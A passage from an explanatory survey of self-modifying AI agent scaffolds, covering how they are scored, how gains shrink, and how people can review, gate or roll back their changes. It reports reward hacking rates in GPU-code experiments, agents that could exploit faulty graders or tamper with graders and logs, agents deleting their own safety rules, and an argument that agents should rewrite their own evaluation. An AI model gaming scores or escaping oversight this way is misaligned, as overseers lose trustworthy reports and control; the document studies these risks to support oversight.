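The agent under revision tries to improve a piece of code, such as a machine learning model or a scheduling algorithm, within a fixed budget, and can see a public score for each attempt. Srikanth and colleagues grade the agent by its average score on private data, which it never sees, across a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent scaffolds. The improver reads earlier agents and their grades, rewrites the best one so far, and keeps the rewrite only if the private grade goes up.

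In eight days the improver proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's hand-built agent on the same tasks. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The acceptance counts alone are weaker evidence of compounding than they appear, because a series of independent attempts would produce about as many improvements. If 100 agents were drawn at random from one pool, the kth would beat all the earlier ones with probability 1/k, giving an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 new records after the first agent. The three runs of AIDE² average 4.3. Independent draws would also set records less and less often, and in the run with seven improvements, five came in the first half.

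Tests on other benchmarks are more informative. Srikanth and colleagues compared the starting agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and the hand-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench of research codebases. In WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a weather model.

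| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| Step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| Step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Weco's hand-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The improvements are real, since the agents got better on tasks that had no influence on the search, but most of the progress came early. The ALE-Bench score rose by 177 points between the start and step 47, or about 3.8 per step, and by 77 points between steps 47 and 85, or about 2.0 per step. Scores on the other three benchmarks barely improved after step 47. This slowdown is unsurprising with a fixed improver, and it gives a baseline that a compounding system would have to beat.

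The final agent differs from the first mainly in its search and memory. The first agent always built on its best solution so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from one idea. The final one maintains five broad strategies (for example, a cautious one and one that rewrites aggressively) and every five steps develops its best solution under a different strategy. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which makes the prompts about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench and 7 times smaller on MLE-Bench. When a run has a spending limit, shorter prompts allow more attempts.

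Reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, also fell. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small GPU programs, measured in isolation, and then inserted the programs into the training of real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program was at least 2% faster in isolation but, in training, crashed or lost more than half of that speed-up. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the first agent to 39% (15 cases) at step 47 and 32% (12 cases) at step 85. Weco's hand-built agent had a rate of 39%.

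The loop had not selected directly for a lower rate, but the private grade probably helped. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score and were rejected only because of the private grade. The final agent also adds to every code-writing prompt a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of the seven rewrites lowered the rate, and the difference of nine cases suggests an effect but is too small to measure it precisely.

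Some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may reflect a repaired measurement rather than better research. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever any test case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The patch is an honest repair, though the agent could have exploited the fault instead.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for compounding with what they call the ignition test. They reason that returns can accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at running the improvement loop than the agent that discovered it. They ran the loop for 50 steps three times with the agent from step 47 as the improver, and three times with Weco's hand-built agent. All six runs began by rewriting the same agent, so the only difference was which agent did the rewriting.

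The average final grades were 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the hand-built one. The discovered agent reached that level after about 20 steps and the hand-built one after about 40, which would be a useful gain in speed if it held up. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive with three runs each, and say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

The discovered agent had matched or beaten the hand-built one on all four outside benchmarks, with a wide margin on two. Its advantage as an improver was much less clear, even though both agents were built for tasks like improving an agent's code. Either the test was too small to detect the advantage, or skill at research tasks only partly carries over to improving agents. The second possibility would weaken the case for the Darwin Gödel Machine's use of task scores as a sign of skill at self-modification.

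### How much the improver's skill matters

Gains compound only if the improver finds larger improvements as it gets better, and there is some evidence that beyond a certain point it doesn't.

In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one improvement procedure for all 24 combinations of eight programming languages and three models. In each of three rounds, a model reads the records of failed bug fixes, diagnoses the cause and edits the agent's prompt, memory, tools or hooks (code that runs at set moments, such as just before the agent submits). The edits don't change the procedure itself, so it is an external optimizer. Each edit comes with a list of tasks it should fix, and the next round checks this prediction.

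Yang and colleagues varied the editing model for one of the 24 combinations, bug fixes in Go with DeepSeek V4 Flash solving the tasks. The starting scaffold solved 18.5% of the held-out tasks. After three rounds, the score was 35.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the editor, 34.2% with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and 33.3% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The standard deviation for this combination is about nine points, so the differences are too small to tell the three editors apart.

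If a much stronger model makes no better edits than a weak one, gradual improvements to the improver's code probably won't help much either. But the procedure guides the editor by sorting failures by type, suggesting which part of the scaffold to change, and rejecting edits that lower the score too much. An agent that modifies itself from scratch has to work out much of this alone. In STOP, where the procedure gave the model far less help, GPT-4 improved its improver, while GPT-3.5 mostly damaged it.

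Yang and colleagues suggest that the editor needs a minimum level of ability, and that above it the structure of the procedure matters more. This would also explain the large gains from freezing and unfreezing the meta agent in the hyperagent experiments, where the first meta agent may have been below that minimum. However, a single combination of language and model is weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody has made the same comparison on a long self-modifying run.

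### Running out of faults to fix

The same study shows in detail why gains shrink. In the run on C++ tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the score on the 20 tasks that guided the search rose from 10.0% to 62.5%, then to 72.5%, where it stayed. In the first round, 16 of the 18 failures happened because the agent added its own cases to the project's test files. These clashed with the tests that the benchmark installs before grading, so correct fixes scored zero. A rule against editing test files removed most of these failures. The second round added a reminder to compile the code and run the failing test before submitting. The third round extended the first rule, with no benefit, and the procedure kept the second version.

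An improver that works like this fixes the biggest fault first, which leaves smaller ones. Suppose a better scaffold could fix a share F of all tasks, and each round fixes a fraction f of what remains of that share. Round k then adds F·f·(1 − f)^k, which is the shrinking case in the formula above, with r = −f. A better improver raises f, so it fixes the faults sooner, but the total gain can't exceed F.

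Several results support the idea that F is what matters. Across the 24 combinations, the share of starting runs with an easily detected fault, such as an edited test file or code that didn't compile, correlates strongly (0.81) with the gain from the search. Of the 256 tasks that the improved scaffolds solved more often than the original ones, 88% had shown one of these faults beforehand. None of the three models gained anything in Python, where they rarely made these mistakes. GPT-5-mini gained little in any language for the same reason, although it was the weakest of the three. It failed because it couldn't find the bug or didn't know how to fix it, which a rule in a scaffold can't help with.

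The size of these gains also depends on how the benchmark grades. An agent that edits a test file gets no credit for the task because of how the grader installs its own tests, though the same edit would often be harmless in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the comparison between scaffolds more reliable than the absolute gains.

They also tested whether the procedure could learn something beyond common practice. They changed the environment so that running the failing test produced an error that named an unusual remedy and that no general habit would get around. The procedure did not learn the remedy, and its new rules were the usual advice on checking one's work. The score fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in the control and from 76.1% to 71.7% when the environment also displayed the error text. A short search with a fixed improver may be too weak a test, but an improver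 that only adds familiar habits will eventually have none left to add.

A scaffold can get past this limit with code that does what the model can't. Gödel Agent, for example, replaced its model calls with a program that solves the Game of 24 by exhaustive search. Such a step enlarges F instead of using it up. It works when a task has a clear procedure that the agent can write down, which most open-ended work lacks.

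How much a stronger scaffold can make up for a weaker model varies from task to task. Srikanth and colleagues tested the first and last scaffolds from the AIDE² run on several models, with a budget of $20 per test run. On ALE-Bench, the last scaffold scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the first scored 1796 with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench, the difference between Fable 5's results with the two scaffolds was within the margin of error.

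The improver and the agent run on the same model, which none of these loops can change. When a developer replaces that model with a stronger one, an external optimizer benefits just as a self-modifying agent does.

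## How do you evaluate an agent that keeps changing?

A benchmark score describes the program that attempted the tasks. The winner of Meta Agent Search was one frozen piece of code, so anyone with the same code and the same model can repeat the test and should get about the same result. The score also depends on the model. Shah and Kathrotia note that a scaffold tuned for one model often does worse with another, sometimes by enough to reverse the order of a leaderboard.

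When an agent rewrites its own code, each score applies to only one version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's headline score is that of the best agent in its archive, and most of the others scored lower. SICA's results varied widely from one version to the next, so a score for SICA means little without a version number.

If an agent changes between tasks, different versions attempt different tasks, so the total score describes a process rather than a single program. Live-SWE-agent is easier to evaluate. It changes during a task but starts every task from the same code, so its score describes a procedure that others can repeat.

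*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) proposes using "self-evolution" for the process of updating and "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established. Under these definitions, an agent can evolve for months without improving.

### One agent, 100 tasks

Suppose an agent works through 100 equally hard tasks and edits itself after each one. Its chance of success rises evenly from 40% on the first task to 60% on the last. Its developers could report any of these figures:

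| What the developers measure | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The starting version on all 100 tasks, with editing switched off | 40% |
| Each task with the version that was current at the time | 50% |
| The final version, frozen, on 100 new tasks of the same kind | 60% |

All three figures are correct. A company that wants to release the final version as a fixed product needs the 60% figure. A company that uses the agent while it is still learning gets 50% over the period, and the customers who bring the first tasks get about 40%. Testing the final version requires new tasks, because its notes may contain what it learned from the original 100.

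The average also doesn't show the improvement, since an agent with a constant 50% chance would have the same expected total. Comparing the two halves of the run is unreliable. Their expected scores are 45% and 55%, but the standard error of the difference is about ten points, so a single run can easily show no improvement or twice the real one.

The agent's score also depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose only one of the 100 tasks prompts the agent to write a good search tool, which raises its chance of success from 40% to 60% on every later task. If that task comes tenth, the agent solves about 58 tasks. If it comes ninetieth, the agent solves about 42, even though the final agent is the same. When the tasks are in random order, the position of this one task gives the expected score a standard deviation of 5.8 points, more than the five points that come from luck on 100 tasks. A confidence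 interval that treats the tasks as 100 independent trials is therefore too narrow, and the only way to find the true spread is to repeat the whole run in different orders.

A useful report on an agent of this kind includes at least the following:

- **Order.** The sequence of the tasks, and the spread of scores over several random sequences.
- **Resets.** What the developers wipe between tasks, such as the conversation, the working folder or the agent's own tools.
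- **Saved state.** The code, prompts, memory and tools that carry over, with a copy from the end of the run. This should include logs. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* doesn't count a log that grows under fixed rules as a change to the scaffold, but the log can still affect later answers.
- **Version.** Which version produced each answer, and whether it had already learned from the task in question.
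- **Feedback.** Whether the agent received the correct answers along the way.

An agent's score depends partly on which version is tested. In Test-Time Harness Evolution, the answers for a batch come from a scaffold that the proposers revised while working on that same batch. Other researchers score the agent on each task before letting it learn from that task. The same agent would usually score higher under the first method.

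### The best scorer may not be the best parent

During a search, the system also uses scores to choose which version to develop next. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine favour high scorers as parents, assuming that an agent that does well on the benchmark will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found it weak.

Their alternative borrows a term from biology. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. For an agent a, Wang and colleagues define clade-metaproductivity as

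CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], with a′ ranging over the clade of a when the search ends.

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, so CMP is the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in a's family. Nobody can know this in advance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the results so far:

estimate(a) = tasks solved by the whole clade ÷ tasks attempted by the whole clade.

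For example, say agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 and 16. Agent B solves 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula makes A almost twice as likely as B to be the next parent. The clade estimates favour B, at 93 of 180 (52%) compared with 66 of 180 (37%) for A.

The estimate is an average, while the definition uses a maximum. Wang and colleagues narrow the gap by giving stronger agents more test attempts, so those agents count for more in the average.

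The program chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's record makes plausible, and picks the agent with the highest draw. Clades with few results have a wide range, so their agents are sometimes picked. The ranges narrow as the budget runs out, so the last edits go mostly to the leading clades.

At each step, the program also decides whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task. It allows roughly N^0.6 agents after N task attempts, or about 55 agents after 800 attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages, and a child that can still edit code attempts 60 tasks, so 800 attempts would be enough to test about 13.

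Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on finished searches. They took the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself, and correlated these scores with the number that each method uses to choose parents. A correlation of 1 would mean that the number ranks parents perfectly. The weighted version counts agents with more test results more heavily.

| Number used to choose parents | 60 SWE-bench tasks, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
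|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA's | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success only loosely. The clade estimate has a clear advantage on Polyglot, but on SWE-bench most of that advantage disappears without the weighting. The weak correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' success also comes partly from how a search grows. Every agent descends from the first one, so the first agent always has the best possible record as an ancestor, although its own score is among the lowest. Early agents generally have more descendants, so they have more chances of producing a high-scoring one. This lowers the correlation even if later agents with high scores make good parents.

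The practical test is whether the search finds better agents. SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine all started from the same agent and had 800 task attempts each. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40.0%, and the best agents from the three methods solved 50.0%, 53.3% and 56.7%, respectively. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3% and the final agents scored 25.4%, 27.1% and 30.5%. The order is the same on both benchmarks, which is encouraging, but on SWE-bench the gaps between successive methods are only two tasks. The scores also come from the same tasks that guided the searches.

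A longer search of 8,000 attempts used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that also appear in Verified. It solved 40.1% of the remaining 207 tasks, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, which is one task fewer than the evolved agent. Wang and colleagues call their agent's design human-level because it solved 48.8% of the same tasks in a further run with GPT-5, while the best officially checked agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3%. The difference is again one task, and the two agents ran on different models, so this run can't show which scaffold is better.

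*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also proves that a program with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, the program can repeat any test, proofs use none of the budget, and every rewrite uses one unit of it. The first assumption fails for an agent that learns while in use, because users also receive answers from its earlier versions.

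### Writing good changes and profiting from them

The clade estimate is based on the scores of an agent and its descendants, and improvement@k measures how much an improver can achieve from a given starting point. Both use the scores of the resulting agents, which depend on how well the edits are written and how well the task-solving model uses them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures these two abilities separately.

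They let one model solve a stream of tasks and another, the improver, revise the scaffold after each batch. For a task-solving model f and an improver e, the gain is

Δ(f, e) = score of f with the final scaffold − score of f with the starting scaffold.

An improver's skill at updating is the average gain it produces across three task-solving models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B). A task-solving model's ability to benefit is its largest gain with any of those same three models as the improver. The improvers could edit only text. On SWE-bench Verified and on SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks that call for specialised procedures, they wrote skills. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools, they could also change prompts and memories.

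The choice of improver made little difference. Among seven models, the best and worst were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark, and their ranking changed between benchmarks. Qwen3-235B was the best improver on SWE-bench, with a gain of 8.2 points, and the worst on MCP-Atlas, with 0.6. On SkillsBench, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. In one task, Opus without a skill omitted a necessary data filter and scored 0.67. With a skill written by either Opus or Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 1.0, and the two skills described the same steps.

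This agrees with Yang, Yang and colleagues' comparison of three editing models on Go bug fixes, and is stronger evidence because it covers more models and more kinds of work. Neither experiment involved an improver that rewrites its own code.

The models varied much more in their ability to benefit. The table shows each model's success rate with the starting scaffold and its largest gain in points.

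| Task-solving model | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% (+5.8) | 3.6% (+1.0) | 3.6% (+4.4) |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7% (+1.1) | 25.0% (+4.3) | 20.7% (+19.3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% (+7.0) | 28.0% (+7.0) | 26.2% (+15.8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% (+15.1) | 42.4% (+3.6) | 66.0% (+2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4% (+3.5) | 54.0% (+3.2) | 73.2% (+2.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6% (+5.8) | 61.0% (+3.6) | 74.2% (+2.6) |

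Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability benefit most. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, loaded a skill in only 25% of its SkillsBench runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did load one, it followed it in 14% of runs, compared with 76% for Opus. It also lost track of the instructions over time. A judge model rated how closely it followed the skill at 0.52 just after loading and 0.13 at the end, while Opus went from 0.89 to 0.80. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of those runs.

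Lin and colleagues suggest that the strong models are near a ceiling because they already solve most of the tasks they can. That is plausible for SWE-bench, but on SkillsBench Opus fails three quarters of the tasks and still gains only 5.8 points. The pattern on SkillsBench is also less clear than the conclusion implies, since the weakest model gained exactly as much as the strongest.

A more basic problem is that the formula defines the gain with the final scaffold, but Lin and colleagues scored each task with the version that was current when the task came up and combined those scores over the stream. In the 100-task example, an agent that rises evenly from 40% to 60% would show a gain of 10 points under this procedure, while the formula gives 20. If the scaffolds in the experiment also improved evenly, their final gains were about twice the reported ones. The differences between improvers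 would double too, to perhaps six points, which would still be small next to the 36 points between Opus and Qwen3-235B on MCP-Atlas before any editing.

If a self-modifying agent improves its score by ten points, it may write unusually good edits or be unusually good at following ordinary ones. To tell which, its developers need to give its edits to a different model and give the agent another improver's edits.

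### A comparison on sixty tasks

Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent with the three systems that edit themselves between versions, on the 60 SWE-bench tasks from the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiment. They ran only their own agent and copied the other scores from Wang and colleagues. GPT-5 mini solved the tasks in every row, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Other conditions differed:

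| System | Solved, of 60 | Starting scaffold | Model that wrote the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 30 (50.0%) | First agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine | GPT-5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 (53.3%) | The same | GPT-5 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 (56.7%) | The same | GPT-5 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 39 (65.0%) | mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini |

With GPT-5 mini, most of the lead probably comes from the better starting scaffold. The first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 24 of these 60 tasks. Xia and colleagues give no score for plain mini-SWE-agent on the same tasks, but it solved 59.8% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 mini. If it did about as well on these 60, it would have beaten all three rivals before writing any tools. On a different sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini solved 60% with plain mini-SWE-agent and 58% when it could write tools.

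SICA's score comes from a search that began to fail after 360 of its 800 attempts because its prompts had grown too long for the model. Unlike Live-SWE-agent, the other three systems used these 60 tasks to choose their best versions, which tends to inflate their scores.

The sample is also small. The five-task gap between Live-SWE-agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine is slightly less than one standard error of the difference, if we treat the two results as independent. On all 500 tasks, also with GPT-5 mini, Live-SWE-agent solved 63.0% and the agent from the longer Huxley-Gödel Machine search solved 61.4%, a difference of eight tasks.

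The table shows that a good simple scaffold, with permission to write tools, can match agents produced by long searches, but it can't show that changing at run time works better than changing between versions. Testing that would require all four systems to start from the same scaffold, with the same limits on steps and spending, and attempt tasks that none of them had used before.

### A benchmark that has worn out

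Most results on self-modifying coding agents come from SWE-bench Verified, which is no longer a good test. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

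Scores are now close to the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived leaderboard, ranks Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. All three ran inside mini-SWE-agent, so the newer models needed no elaborate scaffold.

Honest problem-solving alone can't easily explain both findings. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks have faulty tests. A model that solves 97% of the tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some of those tests reject only unusual solutions and accept the most natural one, so a model could pass them honestly, but a model that remembers the official fix would also pass.

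Scaffold research has almost no room left to measure an improvement with the newest models, since the best possible scaffold could add only 15 tasks. Older comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model are more reliable than the absolute scores, because both scaffolds faced the same faulty tests. These comparisons can still mislead, though, because a search that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep changes that happen to satisfy a faulty test.

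### Improving without test scores

One response is to take the benchmark out of the loop. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a method called ELITE, in which the agent never receives a task score while it is improving itself. SelfSearch also does without scores, but ELITE works mainly from the code:

1. The agent reads its own source code and a short history of earlier edits, and proposes several improvements. Each proposal names a limitation in the present code and a way to fix it.
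2. It implements every proposal separately, each time starting from the same parent, which produces several modified copies.
3. Fixed scripts discard any copy that doesn't compile, lacks a required part or changes something outside the permitted area.
4. The model compares the remaining copies and judges which changes work together, which overlap, which conflict, and which are incomplete or needlessly complex.
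5. It writes the compatible changes into the parent as a single new version. This version takes over only if it passes stricter checks, including a trial of its tool calls and its main loop. Otherwise the parent stays.

Instead of a score, ELITE uses scripts to check that the program runs and has the model read the code to decide what is worth keeping. Other methods rank whole agents, but ELITE can combine the best ideas from several copies without ranking the copies.

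On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 60.0% and ELITE's final agent solved 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, so all three finished within about two tasks of each other. ELITE took about a ninth of the time of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third of the time of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The benchmark did not influence ELITE's choices, so its score is a cleaner measurement than those of the other two systems, which use task results to guide their search.

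The scripts were essential, since performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the filter for broken copies. But a program can pass every check and still perform worse than before. The clean-up instruction in the Meta-Harness search, for instance, looked sensible, and only the test runs revealed its harm. A model that only reads the code could easily approve such a change, and no later step in ELITE would measure the damage. The method depends on the model's judgement of code, so it should work best with strong models and familiar kinds of software.

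Other researchers keep the benchmark but use it less. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine has a reviewer agent assess the work on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation, and the reviewer evolves together with the coding agent. This gives the search an early signal, but if the reviewer's marks rise between rounds 10 and 50, either the agents have improved or the reviewer has become more lenient, and only a fixed test can show which.

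## Where can people inspect, approve or undo a change?

A score doesn't capture everything people need to know before they keep a change, so they also need to be able to read, reject or reverse it. Their opportunities to do so differ greatly between the approaches. For example, a rule might stop a bug-fixing agent from finishing until a test has passed. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, a separate program wrote such a rule into the file `verify.py`. An agent could also write the rule into a copy of itself or into its own running code.

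### One change, three routes

When an external optimizer writes the rule, people act mostly before and after the search. Beforehand they choose the objective, the sample tasks and the search space, which could be `verify.py` alone. During the search the rule is only a scored candidate in an archive, and no users depend on it. Afterwards the developers decide once whether to release it. They can take a month to decide, because the previous version keeps working. If the rule later causes trouble, for example because the agent gets stuck on projects that have no tests, they can reinstall the previous version.

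A narrow search space makes it easier to decide whether to release a change. In *HarnessForge* (2026), the meta-agent may edit only listed fields, such as retry policies, stopping conditions and the format of the memory. Before any test run, a quick check discards candidates that lack required fields or call tools that don't exist. The restriction is meant to let every candidate run under the same evaluator, but because of it, reviewers also know where to look.

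When the agent writes the rule into a copy of itself, a gate can test the copy and a person can read the diff (the lines that differ between the two versions) before the copy is used. *Harmony Harness* (2026) puts each new version through three stages of quick checks, which include building a message from a dummy task and parsing a canned reply. If a version fails, the proposer gets the error message and one chance to repair it. If the repaired version also fails, the program rejects it and restores the last valid parent. Without these checks, the agent's own error handling can hide a broken tool interface, and a whole generation can end up with a score of 0 out of 0.

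Diffs are more useful when people can see why a change was made. *Co-Harness* (2026) stores every version of the scaffold in a numbered folder, with a file that records what changed, in which round, where the diagnosis came from and how the validation score moved. People can go back to the version before a change. But Co-Harness also trains the model between rounds, so restoring an old scaffold would not by itself restore the old agent.

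Rejecting a change late is harder when an agent rewrites its own code than in an offline search, because later versions may already contain the change and depend on it. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox with human oversight, but the loop they describe doesn't require human approval before a new version becomes the parent of others.

When the agent writes the rule into its running code, there is no longer a pause for a person to review it first. A person can only set limits in advance, read the log afterwards and try to undo any damage. Restarting Gödel Agent removes a patch, while reversing an edit to OpenClaw's instruction files requires their git history. Cai and colleagues designed MOSS to restore the pause by asking the user before it installs a rewritten assistant.

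A running agent can still have an automatic gate if someone supplies it with test cases. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) saves cases from earlier work and replays them to validate changes. Its experiments left out the tier of checks in which a model judges the run, because the model would have to re-read the entire record for each judgement. Checks on live work take time and money that could go to the work itself, so developers have a reason to run fewer of them.

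| | Offline design search | Version-by-version self-modification | Run-time self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can set in advance | Objective, sample tasks, search space, budget | The same, plus the editable area and the gate | Permissions, sandbox, step and spending limits |
| Check before a change takes effect | Validation score, then a held-out test and a code review | A gate that tests the copy | Often only whether the code runs |
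| What a reviewer can read | The archive and the final code | A diff and a test record for each version | A log of steps, and any files the agent saved |
| Where approval fits | One release decision | Before a version becomes a parent, and before release | Only where the agent has to stop and ask |
| How to undo a change | Reinstall the previous release | Go back to an earlier version and drop its descendants | Restart or restore files, with outside effects remaining |

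### How much there is to review

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new versions in about two weeks, or roughly six a day. If each diff and its test record took an hour to read, reviewing them all would fill most of one person's working day. In practice there is less to review, because the gate discarded about half the versions, and someone who only wants to approve the final agent can read just the diffs in its lineage. In the eight-day AIDE² run, a reviewer who read only the seven accepted rewrites would have had less than one a day.

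Live-SWE-agent gives a reviewer far more to follow. It gets a reminder to consider making a new tool after every step, and a task can run to 250 steps, though most end sooner. Most reminders produce nothing, but at Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 3.3 tools per task, a 500-task benchmark would still produce about 1,650 scripts. The agent can use each script as soon as it has written it, so anyone who wanted to approve them all would have to interrupt the agent about three times per task on average.

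These counts make run-time change look worse than it is because they ignore how long a change lasts. A script that disappears with its task is much like the dozens of shell commands that any coding agent runs, which nobody approves one at a time. The sandbox limits what the scripts and commands can do, and tests on the finished bug fix catch many of the mistakes. But a flawed child in an archive can pass its flaw on to every descendant. So one sentence that an assistant adds to its own standing instructions deserves more attention than a thousand discarded scripts.

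People can follow the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes largely because testing each version takes so long. SelfSearch skips those tests, and Yang and colleagues limit each editing session to four hours. If its two parallel lines ran without breaks, they would produce their 20 versions in at most 40 hours. That is at least 12 a day, about twice the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them. A few reviewers could still keep up with any of the published searches, but any method that shortens testing also gives them less time to read each version.

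Developers can reduce the review load by keeping edits small. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems that lower the limit on edit size each round and delete code that never runs. Developers can also send only some changes to a person. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that an agent that rewrites other agents' scaffolds needs stricter control than one that repairs ordinary code, and that it should test each change in isolation and pass the risky ones to people.

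The weak point of that arrangement is deciding which changes are risky. If the agent decides, a risky change that it labels as safe takes effect without review. A fixed rule based on what the edit touches would be safer. Any edit to permissions, network access or long-term memory could go to a person for review, while a new way of displaying files could go ahead once it has passed its tests. Such a rule would still miss harmful edits to harmless-looking files, but the agent couldn't get around it by arguing that an edit was safe.

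### What stays out of the agent's reach

No reviewer reads every step, so much of the protection comes from the fixed outer loop. In SelfSearch, which has one of the clearest boundaries, the agent can edit its entire repository, including its instructions and tools, but not the runtime, the separate program that connects the model to the tools. The runtime sets the model and the limits on calls, steps and time. These limits cover the whole session, so the agent can't get around them by starting the loop several times. The runtime also writes the log outside the repository, and later versions of the agent can read earlier logs but not alter them.

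As long as the sandbox is secure, an agent can't switch to a more powerful model, give itself more time or alter the record of its actions, even if it rewrites all of its own code.

Other systems restrict different things. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, only the evaluation, the choice of parent agents and the model are off limits to the agents. AIDE² hides the private grading data from its agents.

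Many of these boundaries exist to keep the experiments clean. Yang and colleagues wanted a stable way to run the agents and record their behaviour while the code kept changing. Zhang and colleagues fixed the choice of parents to isolate the effect of self-modification. Shah and Kathrotia's rule about read-only graders is for security, because a search will find and strengthen any shortcut the set-up leaves open. They list a changed checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) as one warning sign of tampering with a grader or a log.

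The difference in motive matters because a reason that concerns only the experiment no longer applies once the experiment ends. *Hyperagents* states that a fully self-referential algorithm should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including evaluation and the choice of parents. It argues that a system can improve only within the limits set by its fixed parts, and that adding another improver on top merely moves those limits up a level.

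I think the choice of parents and the evaluation call for different treatment. If an agent rewrites the choice of parents badly, the search wastes attempts, but a fixed test will show that progress has slowed. If it rewrites the evaluation, the score no longer measures the same thing, and nothing inside the system can reveal this. The private grade in AIDE² suggests a compromise. An agent could redesign almost everything, including the tests that guide it, as long as changes are kept or rejected based on a grade it can't access.

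For an agent that changes while in use, permissions are the equivalent boundary. Written safety rules are even weaker here than in a fixed agent, because an agent that can edit its instruction file can delete them. The agent can't remove a block enforced by a process it has no access to.

### Two proposals for governing run-time changes

Garralda-Barrio (2026), in *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition*, proposes that an agent should never apply a lasting change to itself directly. It should submit the change as a "HarnessMutation", a formal proposal with a contract that states six things. For the rule in `verify.py`, the contract might read as follows:

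- **Component:** the check that runs before the agent finishes.
- **Fault:** the agent stops without having tested its fix.
- **Expected improvement:** fewer runs that end with an untested change.
- **What must stay the same:** the cost per task remains under its cap.
- **A test that could prove the change wrong:** the success rate on the validation tasks.
- **Conditions for undoing it:** the agent runs out of turns more often than before.

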